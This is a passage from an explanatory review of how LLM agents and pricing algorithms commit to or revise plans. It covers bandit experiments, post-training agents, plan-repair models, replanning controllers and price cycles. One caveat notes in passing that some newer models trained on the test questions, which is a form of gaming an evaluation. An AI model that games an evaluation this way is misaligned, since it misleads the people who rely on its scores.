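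*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* shows that a newer model, GPT-5, can have the same problem. In each of 50 rounds, an agent saw two partners' records and passed an arithmetic question to one of them. One partner was correct 60% of the time and the other 50%. Across 30 runs for each of three models, agents tended to choose the better partner in either almost none or almost all of the rounds. A UCB rule also came to favour one partner, but usually the better one.

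Some wrong choices are unavoidable with so little data. An agent that gave each partner 25 questions would still pick the worse one about a quarter of the time. The models erred by settling after only a few rounds, when their choice was little better than a guess. In the paper's larger experiments, telling agents to balance exploration and exploitation often produced worse results than choosing partners at random.

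A simple rule can produce two clusters like these. Suppose an agent tries each partner once and then always uses the one with the higher observed success rate. There is a 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 probability that the better partner fails its first question and the worse one succeeds. The better partner then has an observed success rate of zero, while the worse partner's rate can fall but never reaches zero. The agent therefore stays with the worse partner permanently in at least 20% of runs.

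Training can make models greedier even as their average results improve. Chen and colleagues trained two small Qwen models on bandit problems, using either rewards or worked examples from a UCB rule. The trained models did about as well as UCB and Thompson sampling, including on runs six times as long as those in training. But they were more likely than the untrained models to abandon the best option early and never return to it. Some of the models rewarded for imitating UCB outperformed it by exploring less. Average regret can hide the harm from exploring too little, because many slightly better runs can outweigh a few disastrous ones.

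Reasoning before answering helps models explore in simple cases. In *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave people and models the same tasks. When the models could reason first, they explored about as much as people did in a ten-round game with two stable options. In a 300-round game with four options whose values kept changing, the models were worse than people at deliberately checking the options they knew least about. The second game is closer to running a shop, where a poor option can later become the best one.

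### Agents that train other models

The strongest evidence of lock-in during long, realistic work comes from agents that train other language models. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), an agent gets up to ten hours to improve a small model's score on a test, using any training method. Nearly all the agents chose supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of good answers. They then refined it through as many as ten versions of the training script. Only agents based on Claude tried reinforcement learning.

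Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, analysed 1,338 of these attempts. They counted a change of strategy only when the agent changed its training algorithm, data source or sequence of training stages, not when it adjusted settings or fixed bugs. The strategy changed in 74 of 3,557 pairs of consecutive training runs, a switch rate of 2.1%. The total number of training runs implies about 4,200 such pairs, so the 3,557 pairs must leave some out.

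The initial choice of training method depended more on the agent than on the task. Claude Code usually began by fine-tuning the whole model, while OpenAI's Codex CLI usually began with a method that takes less compute and adjusts only a small part of the model. This difference held for every combination of test and starting model. Even on AIME 2025, a mathematics exam where final scores stayed close to zero, no agent's switch rate rose above 10.6%.

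A low switch rate isn't necessarily a failure. The attempts that included any training averaged fewer than six training runs, which leaves little room to explore, and the first strategy may have been the best one. Lim and colleagues therefore ran further experiments with Claude Opus 4.6, giving the agent a journal, a library of training techniques and a second agent that reviewed its results. Scores rose, but the agent adopted all 22 of the reviewer's suggestions for improving its current strategy and none of the 21 for switching to another. On one test, the journal recorded that progress had stalled, and the agent wrote a script for reinforcement learning but never ran it.

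The researchers also copied one partly finished attempt for each of three tests and told the agent in each copy to switch to a named alternative strategy. Each copy scored higher than its original, by up to 17.44 percentage points. When the researchers asked the agent to reconsider its strategy without naming an alternative, it never switched. The higher scores are good evidence that a better strategy was available in those attempts. But the researchers chose both the alternative and the moment to switch, and one copy per test can't show how often switching would help. They used an older model because newer ones, including Claude Opus 5, gave highly variable results or trained on the test questions.

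Other studies suggest that lock-in depends partly on the scaffold. *AutoTrainess* (2026) found that GPT-5.4, working with a scaffold designed for this task, tried a wider range of training methods as it identified specific weaknesses. However, it still continued from its best model 322 times and restarted from the original model only 133 times. *TrainExplorer* (2026) attributes lock-in to agents' preference for familiar methods, and uses a separate planning agent to choose the strategy based on published research.

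Some agents also stop searching early when nothing forces them to. In *RSIGym* (2026), GPT agents began training after a median of 11 minutes, compared with 29 for the other agents, and ended their searches sooner, though none had run out of time. This resembles satisficing, which means settling for a good-enough option instead of looking for the best one.

### What decides which failure appears

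The same model can show both failures. Qwen 2.5 7B changed its move every round in nearly all of Lorè and colleagues' games of Harmony, but it was also one of the three models that locked onto a single partner in the 50-round experiment. A fixed tendency to switch or to commit can't explain both results. The tasks and prompts differed in many ways, so the comparison doesn't identify the cause.

Whether an agent commits too early or keeps switching depends partly on how much of the past it considers. In the game with the two partners, an agent that compares complete records and never explores locks onto the worse partner in at least 20% of runs. An agent that looks only at the last answer, and changes partner after every mistake, switches on 44% of rounds for as long as the game lasts. The prompt in that experiment gave the models each partner's full record, which made the first kind of behaviour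 easier. A shop agent that reads mainly about yesterday's takings is closer to the second.

Raising a model's temperature, the setting that controls randomness in its output, can also make it switch erratically. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, models chose between an option that paid off 75% of the time and one that paid off 25% of the time. At the lowest temperature, Gemini 2.5 switched after 1% of its losses and chose the better option 98% of the time. At the highest, it switched after 51% of losses and 32% of wins, and chose the better option 65% of the time. The added randomness replaced Gemini's rigidity with erratic switching, but didn't make it any better at deciding when to check the other option. DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 stayed rigid at every temperature.

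An agent can also stick rigidly to one strategy while changing the details erratically. On the mathematics exam, Lim and colleagues' agent adjusted its training settings back and forth and repeated attempts that its journal already listed as failures, all without changing strategy. The first version of RetailBench found a milder form of this, in which detailed plans changed more than broad ones. Details are easy to change and produce quick results, while a new strategy means setting aside work the agent has already done. Measuring only strategy changes or only detail changes would therefore misrepresent such an agent.

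The effect of asking an agent to reconsider also seems to vary. The training agent kept its strategy whenever the researchers asked it to reconsider, but models in Ozer and Nti's questionnaire usually changed their answers when asked again under pressure. This may be because the training agent had already put hours of work into its strategy, while the models could change a questionnaire answer without effort.

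Lim and colleagues recommend that agents explicitly decide whether to continue or switch after every evaluation. This could help an agent that would otherwise spend ten hours refining a poor approach. But an agent running a shop might switch far too often if it made this decision every evening, with only one more day of noisy sales data each time.

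## When to keep, repair or replace a plan

How often an agent should reconsider its strategy depends partly on how much time and reasoning that takes. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman argued that people have too little of either to weigh every option at every moment. On his account, forming an intention settles a question, so they can stop deliberating and act. A shopkeeper who has decided to keep prices low for two weeks doesn't compare all possible prices each morning. She only has to work out how to carry out the decision, and she can dismiss options that conflict with it, such as ordering premium packaging.

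On Bratman's account, people who have formed an intention tend not to reconsider it, though they still can. This habit will sometimes make them miss a better option, but it can be worth having because it saves time and lets other people rely on their decisions.

### Bold and cautious agents

In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991), David Kinny and Michael Georgeff tested how often an agent should reconsider its plan. They used a version of Tileworld, a simulated grid on which holes appear and disappear, and an agent scored points by reaching a hole before it vanished. Bold agents finished their current plan before making another, while cautious agents reconsidered along the way. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious ones spent time planning that they could have spent moving. Cautious agents did better when the world changed fast and planning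 took little time, because they noticed sooner that a hole had gone.

Suppose a hole is 12 steps away, each step takes one unit of time, and making a plan takes two. A bold agent, which plans only once, arrives after 14 units. An agent that replans before every step needs 36. But if the hole vanishes after the third step, the bold agent walks the remaining nine steps for nothing.

Most agents can choose an interval between these extremes. Suppose each check of the plan costs c, the plan has a probability h of breaking at any step, and each step on a broken plan wastes L. An agent that checks every k steps will follow a broken plan for about k/2 steps before it notices. Its average cost per step is roughly:

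c/k + hLk/2

This is lowest when:

k = √(2c / (hL))

If a check takes as much effort as one wasted step and the plan has a 2% chance of breaking at each step, the agent should check every ten steps. If the world changes four times as fast, it should check every five. Reducing the effort of each check to a quarter also halves the interval. The formula is approximate and assumes that every check is accurate.

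### How much a revision changes

An agent that finds a fault in its plan can repair the plan, changing only the broken part, or replan, producing a new one. *Plan Stability* (Fox, Gerevini, Long and Serina, 2006) compares the two by measuring the distance between the old plan and its replacement, which is the number of actions that appear in only one of them. If a delivery plan loses two actions and gains three, the distance is five. A revision with a smaller distance is more stable.

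*When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) cites Fox and colleagues' results from DriverLog-Time, a set of transport planning problems. Repair changed 8.9% of the original plan's first-step actions, compared with 66.0% for replanning. They also reported that as little as 15–20% of a plan could survive replanning, and that repair's advantage grew with problem size.

They argued that stability matters because people and other agents rely on predictable plans. If a driver has already loaded a van, a new plan that sends the goods in a different van wastes that work, even if its route is slightly shorter. But stability doesn't measure quality, since an agent that keeps a failing plan has a distance of zero from its original plan. Repair also doesn't always save computing time. Nebel and Koehler proved in 1995 that reusing a plan is no faster than planning from scratch in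 the worst case, and that changing the plan as little as possible can be harder than planning from scratch.

A 2026 experiment with travel-planning agents by Yuan and colleagues found a similar difference in stability. Tewari reports that repair methods kept 86–92% of an itinerary, while full replanning kept 57–65%. A method that repairs the plan level by level won or tied on success in all but one case. Full replanning did better when several disruptions occurred together and the strongest model made the new plan. With the same model and a single disruption, the two methods tied on success, but repair was six times more stable.

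### A threshold for damage

Tewari's purely theoretical paper from November 2026 offers a formula for choosing between repair, replanning and giving up. Tewari works at Omega Venture Partners, an investment firm focused on AI, and discloses holding investments that the subject could affect. More than a million numerical checks confirm that the algebra is consistent, but they don't test whether real agents or businesses fit the assumptions.

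The model begins when something breaks a plan of n actions. The damage, d, is the share of actions that the agent has to recheck, including later ones that depended on the broken part. The agent has three options, with these payoffs:

Repair: V − Δ(d) − c_R(d) − σ × δ_R(d) × n

Replan: V − c_P − σ × δ_P × n

Abandon: W

V is the value of completing the best plan still available. Δ(d) is how much worse the repaired plan is than that best plan. c_R(d) and c_P are the value lost in working out a repair and a new plan, respectively. δ_R(d) and δ_P measure how far the repaired and new plans move from the old one, per action, and σ is the loss each unit of change causes to those who rely on the plan. W is the value of doing something else, such as passing the job to a person.

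Repair becomes less attractive as damage increases because all its drawbacks grow, while those of replanning stay the same. If replanning is worth more than abandoning the job, the agent should repair damage below some threshold and replan above it. If abandoning is worth more, the agent should repair light damage and otherwise give up.

In the paper's default settings, a plan has 30 actions and is worth 40 points. Producing a new plan subtracts 3 points. The new plan differs from the old one by 24 units, and each unit subtracts another 0.25 points, so replanning is worth 40 − 3 − 6 = 31 points. For repair, the settings are Δ(d) = 8d^1.5, c_R(d) = 6d^1.2 and δ_R(d) = 0.25d.

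| Share of plan damaged | Quality lost by repairing | Cost of the repair and its changes | Value of repairing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.72 | 1.24 | 38.04 | Repair |
| 50% | 2.83 | 3.55 | 33.62 | Repair |
| 80% | 5.72 | 6.09 | 28.19 | Replan, for 31.00 |

The agent switches from repairing its plan to replanning at about 65% damage. If changes did not burden other people, that threshold would fall to about 32%. If passing the job to a person were worth 35 points, the agent would never replan, but would repair the plan up to about 41% damage and hand over the job beyond that.

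The damage from one broken action depends on the plan's structure. If every action is equally likely to break, the expected number of actions to recheck is 1 + R/n, where n is the number of actions in the plan and R is the number of pairs in which one action depends on the other, directly or through intermediate steps. This averages 15.5 actions for a single chain of 30, where each action depends on the one before, and 5.5 for three independent chains of ten. At the 32% threshold, the agent would need to replan after 70% of breakages in the single chain and 10% in the three chains.

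A shop relaunch is therefore easier to repair if photography, supplier contracts and delivery arrangements can proceed separately. The calculation overstates the damage when the agent can find a direct substitute. For example, if one courier drops out and another offers the same service, the later steps can continue unchanged.

### Finding out how bad the damage is

The agent may know that something has broken but not how much. Tewari calculates when checking is worth the points it uses up. Suppose the damage in the 30-action plan is equally likely to be 50% or 80%. Without checking, the agent should replan, which earns 31 points. If it checks first, it can repair the plan when the damage is 50%, which earns 33.62 points, and replan when it is 80%. That averages 32.31 points, so the agent should check if doing so uses up less than 1.31 points.

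If the agent already knows that the damage is 80% or more, checking has no value, because the result can't change its decision. An agent whose disruptions are always severe can simply always replan. This model allows for uncertainty before the agent checks, but it assumes that the check reveals the exact damage. A day's sales figures, for example, don't reveal the exact value of a pricing strategy.

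### When planning costs almost nothing

Language models can write a new plan in seconds, so Tewari asks what happens as the effort of replanning approaches zero. A new plan is then at least as good as a repaired one. If nobody relies on the old plan, the best policy in the basic model is to replan after every disturbance. Tewari concludes that once replanning takes no effort, an agent's only reason to keep its plan is that other people or agents depend on it.

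When the penalty for making a new plan is lower, changes must also set others back more before repair is justified. In the example with 50% damage, repair beats a new plan with a 3-point penalty if each unit of change sets others back at least 0.12 points. If the new plan has no penalty, the figure rises to 0.27. Tewari therefore recommends that designers penalise agents for every change they make to a plan. But above about 0.67 points per unit, repair beats replanning under these settings even when the entire plan is destroyed, so a designer who sets the penalty too high could lock an agent into patching a useless plan.

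Changing a plan can be expensive even when nobody else relies on it, and the claim about free planning depends on the model leaving out that expense. For example, part of the invented shop's $15 switching cost is for repricing work, which free planning doesn't reduce. A designer could add the cost of that work to σ, but then σ would no longer measure only the cost to others.

The basic model also assumes that the agent knows what each plan is worth. Suppose the agent writes five new plans, each exactly as good as the current one, and its estimates of all six contain independent random errors of the same typical size. The current plan will look best only one time in six, so the agent will replace it the other five times and gain nothing. When planning takes fewer resources, the agent can compare the current plan with more alternatives, so it makes this mistake more often.

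The checking formula shows how noise can justify commitment even when thinking is free. If a check costs nothing but gives a false alarm with probability f, and each false alarm costs S, then fS takes the place of c:

k = √(2fS / (hL))

Suppose the whole $15 switching cost is repricing work. An agent using strategy A and judging it by one day's takings would have a false alarm on 43% of its checks. Each false alarm would cost about $30, for switching away and back. If A has a 1% chance each day of becoming the worse strategy, and using it then loses $10 a day, the best interval between checks is about 16 days. This costs about $1.60 a day, compared with about $13 for checking every day. These figures leave out the earnings lost while the agent mistakenly uses strategy B.

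An agent can reduce this loss by using its evidence better, with methods such as UCB rules or Thompson sampling. If switching also carries no penalty, an agent that weighs all its results correctly gains nothing by refusing to reconsider, which supports Tewari's claim. But an agent that overreacts to its latest result can benefit from a fixed commitment. This is close to Bratman's original argument, which is based on limited time rather than poor judgement.

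### Requiring a clear advantage before changing

Hysteresis is a rule that requires more evidence to leave a strategy than to stay with it. Suppose an agent's estimates of a plan's value have errors with a standard deviation of 5 points. A new plan that is only as good as the current one will look better half the time. If the agent switches only when the new plan leads by at least 10 points, it will switch to such a plan 8% of the time. The rule also blocks some good changes, because a plan that is truly 5 points better will reach the required lead only 24% of the time.

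Tewari shows that hysteresis can be worthwhile even when the agent sees everything accurately. In an extended version of the model, a plan gradually stops fitting its surroundings, and the agent can keep the plan, repair it, make a new one or abandon the goal. If every revision carries a fixed penalty, the agent should tolerate a small mismatch and keep following a plan it wouldn't choose if it were starting afresh.

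For example, an outdated delivery arrangement might lose a shop $4 a day and cost $60 to replace. If the new arrangement would last only ten days before becoming outdated too, it would save $40, so the shop should keep the old one. If it would last 30 days, it would save $120 and be worth the cost.

The example also explains an apparent conflict with the Tileworld results, in which rapid change favoured agents that reconsidered often. In Tewari's simulations, more frequent disruptions made the agent tolerate a larger mismatch in 22 of 25 sets of parameters, because each repair would soon be out of date. The results differ because a route in Tileworld is worthless once its hole has vanished, while an outdated delivery arrangement still delivers most of the goods.

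Repeated repairs can also make a plan harder to manage. The extended model counts repairs since the last complete rebuild and applies a penalty that grows with each one. Once this penalty exceeds the saving from another repair, the agent should start again. A software agent might follow a similar rule, patching a program several times before redesigning the faulty component. Tewari notes that the assumption that repairs complicate a plan can fail, because some repairs simplify it.

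### Experiments on how often agents may revise

The first version of RetailBench compared its rule of fixing the strategy each morning with schedules in which the agent reflected on its decisions at the end of each day or after every action. Shops survived an average of 62.6 days with the fixed strategy, 59.1 with daily reflection and 53.1 with reflection after every action. These results seem to favour less frequent revision.

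The results for individual models are less clear:

| Model | Strategy fixed during the day | Reflection once a day | Reflection after every action |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 52.4 days | 55.0 days | 51.7 days |
| Kimi K2 | 54.3 days | 58.3 days | 51.7 days |
| GPT-5.2 | 81.0 days | 64.0 days | 56.0 days |

The fixed strategy's lead over daily reflection comes entirely from GPT-5.2. The other two models survived about three days longer, on average, with daily reflection. GPT-5.2's average equals its longest run on every schedule, so for each schedule either all its runs lasted the same number of days or there was only one run. Zhang and colleagues describe three runs for each model, but the unrounded fixed-strategy averages for GLM-4.6 (52.40 days) and Kimi K2 (54.25 days) can't be averages of three whole numbers. They do report that the fixed strategy also beat daily reflection across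 all eight models they tested.

Of these three schedules, reflection after every action kept the shop open for the shortest time for every model, though for GLM-4.6 the difference from the fixed strategy was less than a day. The fixed-strategy version also gave the agent a separate planning stage, in which it could examine the shop but not change it, and that may have helped by itself. Earnings also mattered, and GPT-5.2 earned more per day when it reflected after every action than when it reflected daily, although its shop closed sooner.

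Frequent revision worked much better in an experiment by Lu, Chen and colleagues (*PilotRL*, 2025). They trained an eight-billion-parameter model to write plans and carry them out, then tested it on BabyAI, a simulated world where an agent moves between rooms and handles objects.

| Plan updated | Success rate | Average steps taken |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | 68.24% | 15.8 |
| Every two steps | 62.57% | 18.2 |
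| Every five steps | 53.28% | 24.5 |

Updating the plan every five steps instead of every step lowered the success rate by 14.96 percentage points. Lu and colleagues explain that frequent updates allowed the agent to correct errors before they accumulated. In BabyAI, an agent that meets a locked door needs a key of the same colour, so it gains nothing by following its old plan for four more steps. Its observation of the door is immediate and reliable, unlike a day's sales figures.

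Each update also revised only the remaining steps. The agent could make small corrections without abandoning its overall approach, so the experiment doesn't show that frequent changes of strategy are useful. It used a single small model whose training method updated the plan at every step, which may have disadvantaged the schedules with less frequent updates.

A failed step can be a good reason to revise a plan even when constant revision is unnecessary. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) had agents carry out tasks on live websites. When an agent repeatedly failed to complete a subgoal, it could either continue from the last successful one or write a new plan. One round of this substantially improved the success rate. The revisions helped because the agents had learned something about the website from their failed attempts, not because the plans became more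 conventional. The revised plans matched human-written plans less closely than the originals did.

### Minimum waiting times

A designer can limit how often an agent revises its plan by making it wait. *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck* (Liu, You and colleagues, 2026) describes BRACE, a controller that does this for robots that plan with a language model. A robot may request a new plan after it drops an object or finds another robot in its way. Each request adds delay, which can cause further problems that lead to more requests.

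BRACE has two waiting times. The cooldown is the minimum number of steps between calls to the planner. The commit window is the minimum number of steps for which the robot must follow a changed plan before replacing it. The controller allows replanning only when:

there is a reason to replan, and steps since the last call ≥ δ, and steps since the last change ≥ ω

Suppose the cooldown, δ, is three steps and the commit window, ω, is five. If the planner changes the plan at step 10, the robot can't call the planner again until step 15. If the robot calls it then and the planner keeps the same plan, the robot can call it again at step 18. Repeated failures can override both limits, so the robot doesn't have to follow a hopeless plan until they expire.

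In a difficult simulated task where robots pass a shoe to each other, robots using BRACE succeeded 80% of the time. Those with no replanning, a frozen plan, or unrestricted replanning never succeeded. Replanning less often can't explain BRACE's success, because it called the planner 36.8 times per attempt, compared with 30.4 for the unrestricted system. BRACE also shortened the text sent to the planner, which made each call faster.

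Tests on a real robot arm better fit the idea that fewer revisions help. Compared with unrestricted replanning, BRACE raised success from 24% to 40% when the robot picked up fruit, and from 12% to 32% when it pushed an object to a target. Planner calls per attempt fell from 3.4 to 1.9 in the fruit task and from 3.8 to 2.2 in the pushing task. Each method had 25 attempts per task, and the shorter text may again explain some of the improvement. The drop in planner calls may also be partly a result of better performance, because a robot that makes fewer mistakes has less reason to replan.

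Liu and colleagues varied the waiting times separately in a simplified simulation where robots could deadlock. They also varied how many recent steps the controller checked for signs of deadlock before responding.

| Waiting times | Deadlock evidence from 1 step | From 3 steps | From 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.3% success | 25.0% | 6.7% |
| Commit window of 2 steps | 75.0% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
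| Cooldown of 3 steps | 81.7% | 18.3% | 5.0% |
| Both | 78.3% | 15.0% | 3.3% |

Waiting never improved the success rate. With the quickest detection of deadlocks, it also increased calls to the planner from about 14 per attempt to between 22 and 24. A stuck robot that has to wait stays stuck and keeps producing reasons to replan. This is the clearest evidence on BRACE's waiting times themselves, and it counts against using them when the signal to replan is reliable. They might still help when the signal is noisy, but this experiment didn't test that.

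### Committing before the facts are known

An agent may have to choose how far ahead to plan before it has seen much of its surroundings. In *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared short and long planning commitments. Agents with short commitments planned only with facts they had observed. Those with long commitments guessed the missing facts, planned all the way to the goal, and revised the plan when an action failed.

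One task was to find a coin in a nine-room building. The agent knew which room held the coin but couldn't see how the rooms were connected. In some trials, agents with long commitments received accurate statistics about the layout, such as that one room was west of another 83% of the time. The other task was to move household objects, and agents could use common sense about which things belong in which rooms.

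Both approaches completed similar shares of the tasks. In the coin task without statistics, long plans failed much more often and saved few calls to the language model. With statistics, long plans needed about 40% fewer calls but still failed more often than short plans. One exception came from the household task, where agents with long commitments had fewer failures and fewer calls when the models wrote formal descriptions for a separate planning program to solve.

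Starting with long plans and switching to short ones after a set number of failures sometimes gave better results. When the model wrote its plans directly, this mixed approach reduced failures and needed only about as many calls as long plans. It worked less well in some other versions, partly because one model lost track of which room it was in.

Huang and colleagues recommend long commitments when an agent has reliable background knowledge and can easily undo a mistake, as when it browses a familiar website. They recommend short ones when knowledge is poor or failure has serious consequences, as in a laboratory procedure. The advice needs testing outside these two simulations. The statistics described the test problems perfectly, and the models often treated likely connections as certain. The agents with short commitments never received the statistics, so the comparison doesn't separate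 the value of planning further ahead from the value of having more information.

### Tasks that favour frequent revision

Frequent revision works well when feedback is clear and quick and the plan is easy to change. A locked door, a closed road and a failed software test all provide this kind of feedback. Delaying a revision is especially wasteful when the rest of the plan depends on the failed step. A long evaluation window is better suited to tasks where results are noisy or delayed and each change has lasting downsides, as with a pricing strategy.

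Many jobs contain both kinds of decision, so one schedule for the entire agent is often a poor choice. The shop agent could use different rules for different parts of its work:

| Decision | What new information tells the agent | Cost of changing | When to reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery route | A closed road blocks the route immediately | A short detour | As soon as the road closes |
| Fix to the shop's software | A repeatable test shows whether it works | Usually one undo | After each test |
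| Supplier | A bankruptcy is decisive, but one late parcel is weak evidence | New contracts and delivery times | Immediately after a bankruptcy; otherwise after a set number of orders |
| Pricing strategy | One day's takings reveal little | $15, plus any lasting effect on customers | At the end of a planned test, or when cash falls below a limit |

With these rules, the agent could reroute a van ten times in a day without reconsidering its pricing strategy. It could also respond if a supplier went bankrupt during a two-week pricing test. If the bankruptcy affected only one product, the agent could replace that product and continue the test with the others. If it affected most of the range, the test would no longer compare the same goods, and the agent would have to restart it.

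## Price swings when sellers' algorithms react to each other

A pricing agent can change its prices every day without changing its strategy, because it reacts to its rivals' prices. Automatic pricing is common: *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites a sample of over 1,600 best-selling products on Amazon in which more than a third of sellers had automated their prices by 2015. When two such sellers react to each other, prices can climb, collapse or cycle although neither seller has changed its rule. In a log of one seller's prices, this can look like strategy thrashing.

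### A book for $23.7 million

In spring 2011, a researcher in biologist Michael Eisen's lab tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, a 1992 book on developmental biology. Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones, the cheaper of which cost $1,730,045.91. Eisen tracked the prices of the two new copies for more than a week and worked out how the sellers were setting them, as he describes in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011).

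Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times the price of the other, bordeebook. A few hours later, bordeebook raised its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's. A full round therefore multiplied both prices by:

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684

The recorded prices fit this closely. Starting from $1,730,045.91, the multipliers give prices of nearly $2.8 million for both copies two steps later, less than $5,000 apart, as Eisen saw the next day. They then give bordeebook a price within $2 of the $3,536,675.57 he recorded that evening. After eight more rounds, the calculated price is within $50 of the $23,698,655.93 peak, and rounding in the multipliers would explain the difference. At one round a day, a price of about $135 would take seven weeks to reach that peak.

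Each rule makes some sense by itself. Eisen thought that profnath had a copy and wanted to be the cheapest seller by a small margin. He guessed that bordeebook had no copy and was relying on its better customer ratings to attract a buyer, and would then buy the book from someone else. If each seller had faced a competitor whose price stayed at $100, profnath would have kept charging $99.83 and bordeebook $127.06. Prices spiraled upward only because the two multipliers had a product greater than 1 and neither rule had an upper limit. If bordeebook's multiplier had been 0.99, both prices would have fallen by about 1.2% a round.

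On 19 April, profnath cut its price to $106.23 and bordeebook followed with $134.97. Four days later the price had climbed again, to $237.19, according to *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (Anderson, 2011). The old multipliers would have taken bordeebook's price to $217 after two rounds or $275 after three, so one of the sellers may have adjusted its rule.

### Why undercutting can go round in circles

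The book's price rose in steps and then crashed. An Edgeworth cycle reverses this pattern, with rivals undercutting each other step by step until one of them jumps back to a high price. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole showed in *A Theory of Dynamic Oligopoly, II* (1988) that such a cycle can be an equilibrium, meaning that neither seller could earn more by changing only its own pricing rule. In their model, as Calvano and colleagues describe it, two firms take turns setting a price, keep it for two periods, and respond only to the rival's current price.

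A small invented market shows how this works. Two shops sell the same soap, which they buy for $4 a box. Each day ten customers buy one box each from the cheaper shop, or split evenly if the prices are equal, and nobody will pay more than $10. The shops reprice on alternate days, use whole dollars and never go below $5. If each shop wants the highest average profit over the long run, it is an equilibrium for both to follow this table:

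| Rival's price | Shop's reply |
|---|---|
| $10 | $9 |
| $9 | $8 |
| $8 | $7 |
| $7 or $6 | $5 |
| $5 | Stay at or move to $5 with probability 11/16; jump to $10 with probability 5/16 |

Undercutting is profitable because it wins every customer. When the rival charges $10, matching it brings in five customers and $30 of profit, while charging $9 brings in ten customers and $50. Below $8, the shop skips $6 and goes straight to $5. At $6 it would earn $20, but the rival would take all its customers the next day by charging $5. At $5 it earns only $10, but nobody can undercut it.

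At $5, the shops share the customers and earn $5 a day each. A shop that jumps to $10 sells nothing that day or the next, when its rival undercuts it at $9, but it can then charge $8 and earn $40. Both shops would prefer the other to jump, since the one that waits gets the first chance to undercut. A shop does better to wait if its rival always jumps immediately, and to jump if its rival never does. The probability of 5/16 makes waiting and jumping equally profitable.

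A full cycle takes 7.2 days on average, and each shop earns an average of $11.25 a day, more than twice what it would earn if both stayed at $5. Neither shop could raise its average by switching to another rule while its rival followed the table.

The shop's strategy is the entire table, which never changes. An auditor looking at one shop's prices might well conclude that it is thrashing, because it keeps leaving $10 and returning to it at unpredictable times, without any new information about its customers.

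The example depends on the delay between moves. If the rival could reply within seconds, a shop that undercut it would not get a day's extra sales. Calvano and colleagues call this kind of commitment to a price controversial for software, which can reprice very quickly. Maskin and Tirole's model also has equilibria in which the price stays constant, so the theory doesn't predict which pattern a market will follow.

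### Sellers that learn from experience

The soap shops start out with a good rule. Calvano and colleagues studied sellers that begin with no knowledge of the market and learn by trial and error, using a method called Q-learning. Each seller has a table of estimates, Q(s, a), of the long-run value of charging price a in situation s, where the situation is a record of recent prices. After each round the seller updates one entry:

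new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, a′)]

Here π is the profit the algorithm has just earned and s′ is the situation it is now in. The last term is the value of the best price available in that situation. The discount factor δ reduces the weight of future profit, and the learning rate α sets how far one result moves the estimate.

For example, suppose the soap shops set their prices at the same time, with α = 0.1 and δ = 0.9. After a day when both charged $10, one shop estimates that charging $9 is worth $300. It charges $9, its rival stays at $10, and it earns $50. If the best entry for the new situation is $280, the estimate becomes 0.9 × 300 + 0.1 × (50 + 252) = $300.20. Later the rival learns to charge $8 after a day when both charged $10. The first shop charges $9 again and earns nothing. If the best next entry is still $280, its estimate falls to $295.38.

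The value of charging $9 has changed because the rival learned something, even though customers and costs are the same. If the first shop now tries a different price, the rival's estimates become out of date too. Each seller also occasionally charges a random price to gather information, which gives the other more changes to learn from. Q-learning can find the best policy when a single learner faces a stable environment, but Calvano and colleagues point out that this isn't guaranteed when several learners compete.

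In their simulations, the sellers nevertheless settled. Across 1,000 sessions for each set of conditions, prices typically ended up somewhat below the monopoly level and well above the competitive one. Punishment kept prices high. When one seller cut its price, the other responded with low prices for a limited time, and both then gradually returned to their earlier prices. A log of the punishing seller alone would show an abrupt reversal and a slow recovery, which would be hard to understand without the rival's prices.

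Learning took hundreds of thousands of rounds. Even 100,000 rounds would take 274 years at one price change a day, though software can change prices much more often. *Artificial Collusion*, a critique of this research, concludes that Q-learning reaches such equilibria only on timescales that don't matter to a firm. It also criticizes the simulations for requiring competitors to use the same algorithm.

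Prices are more likely to cycle when sellers take turns setting them. In *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, Klein (2021) had Q-learning sellers do this, as in Maskin and Tirole's model. With few possible prices, the sellers could learn to hold a high one. As the number of possible prices grew, they increasingly ended in cycles, with average prices still above the competitive level. Siegieda (2026), studying the same set-up, warns that averages hide differences between runs, since some settle at the monopoly price, others at a different fixed price, and the rest cycle around an average in a similar range.

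These cycles can continue after the sellers stop learning. *Strategic Information Disclosure in Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) freezes the rules its sellers have at the end of training and maps which prices follow which. The number of possible price pairs is limited, so the market must eventually enter a group of pairs that it never leaves. If that group contains more than one pair, prices can keep moving forever even though both sellers' rules are fixed.

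Other learning algorithms give different results. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) paired sellers using seven standard methods in a market where the cheapest seller wins every customer. After ten million rounds, 20 of the 21 pairings without a UCB seller had reached the competitive price range, while two UCB sellers facing each other stayed near the maximum price. Knowing that both sellers are learning is therefore not enough to predict high prices or endless swings.

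*Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning* (2025) draws the bolder conclusion that price cycles with a high average are evidence that the algorithms' designers colluded. It argues that designers who each tuned their own algorithm for profit wouldn't choose settings that produce such cycles. But that analysis concerns drivers choosing routes, and extending it to prices is a conjecture. The soap example shows that a cycle with above-minimum prices can also arise when two sellers each pursue only their own profit.

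### Petrol stations and Amazon sellers

Leon Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing Facilitates Tacit Collusion* (2022) examines real sellers who use automatic repricing on Amazon. Many of their rules undercut rivals, but some also return regularly to a high price, which leads competitors' rules to raise their prices too. The result resembles an Edgeworth cycle, except that a seller has programmed the reset in advance, so a price that jumps every night under such a rule is not a sign of indecision.

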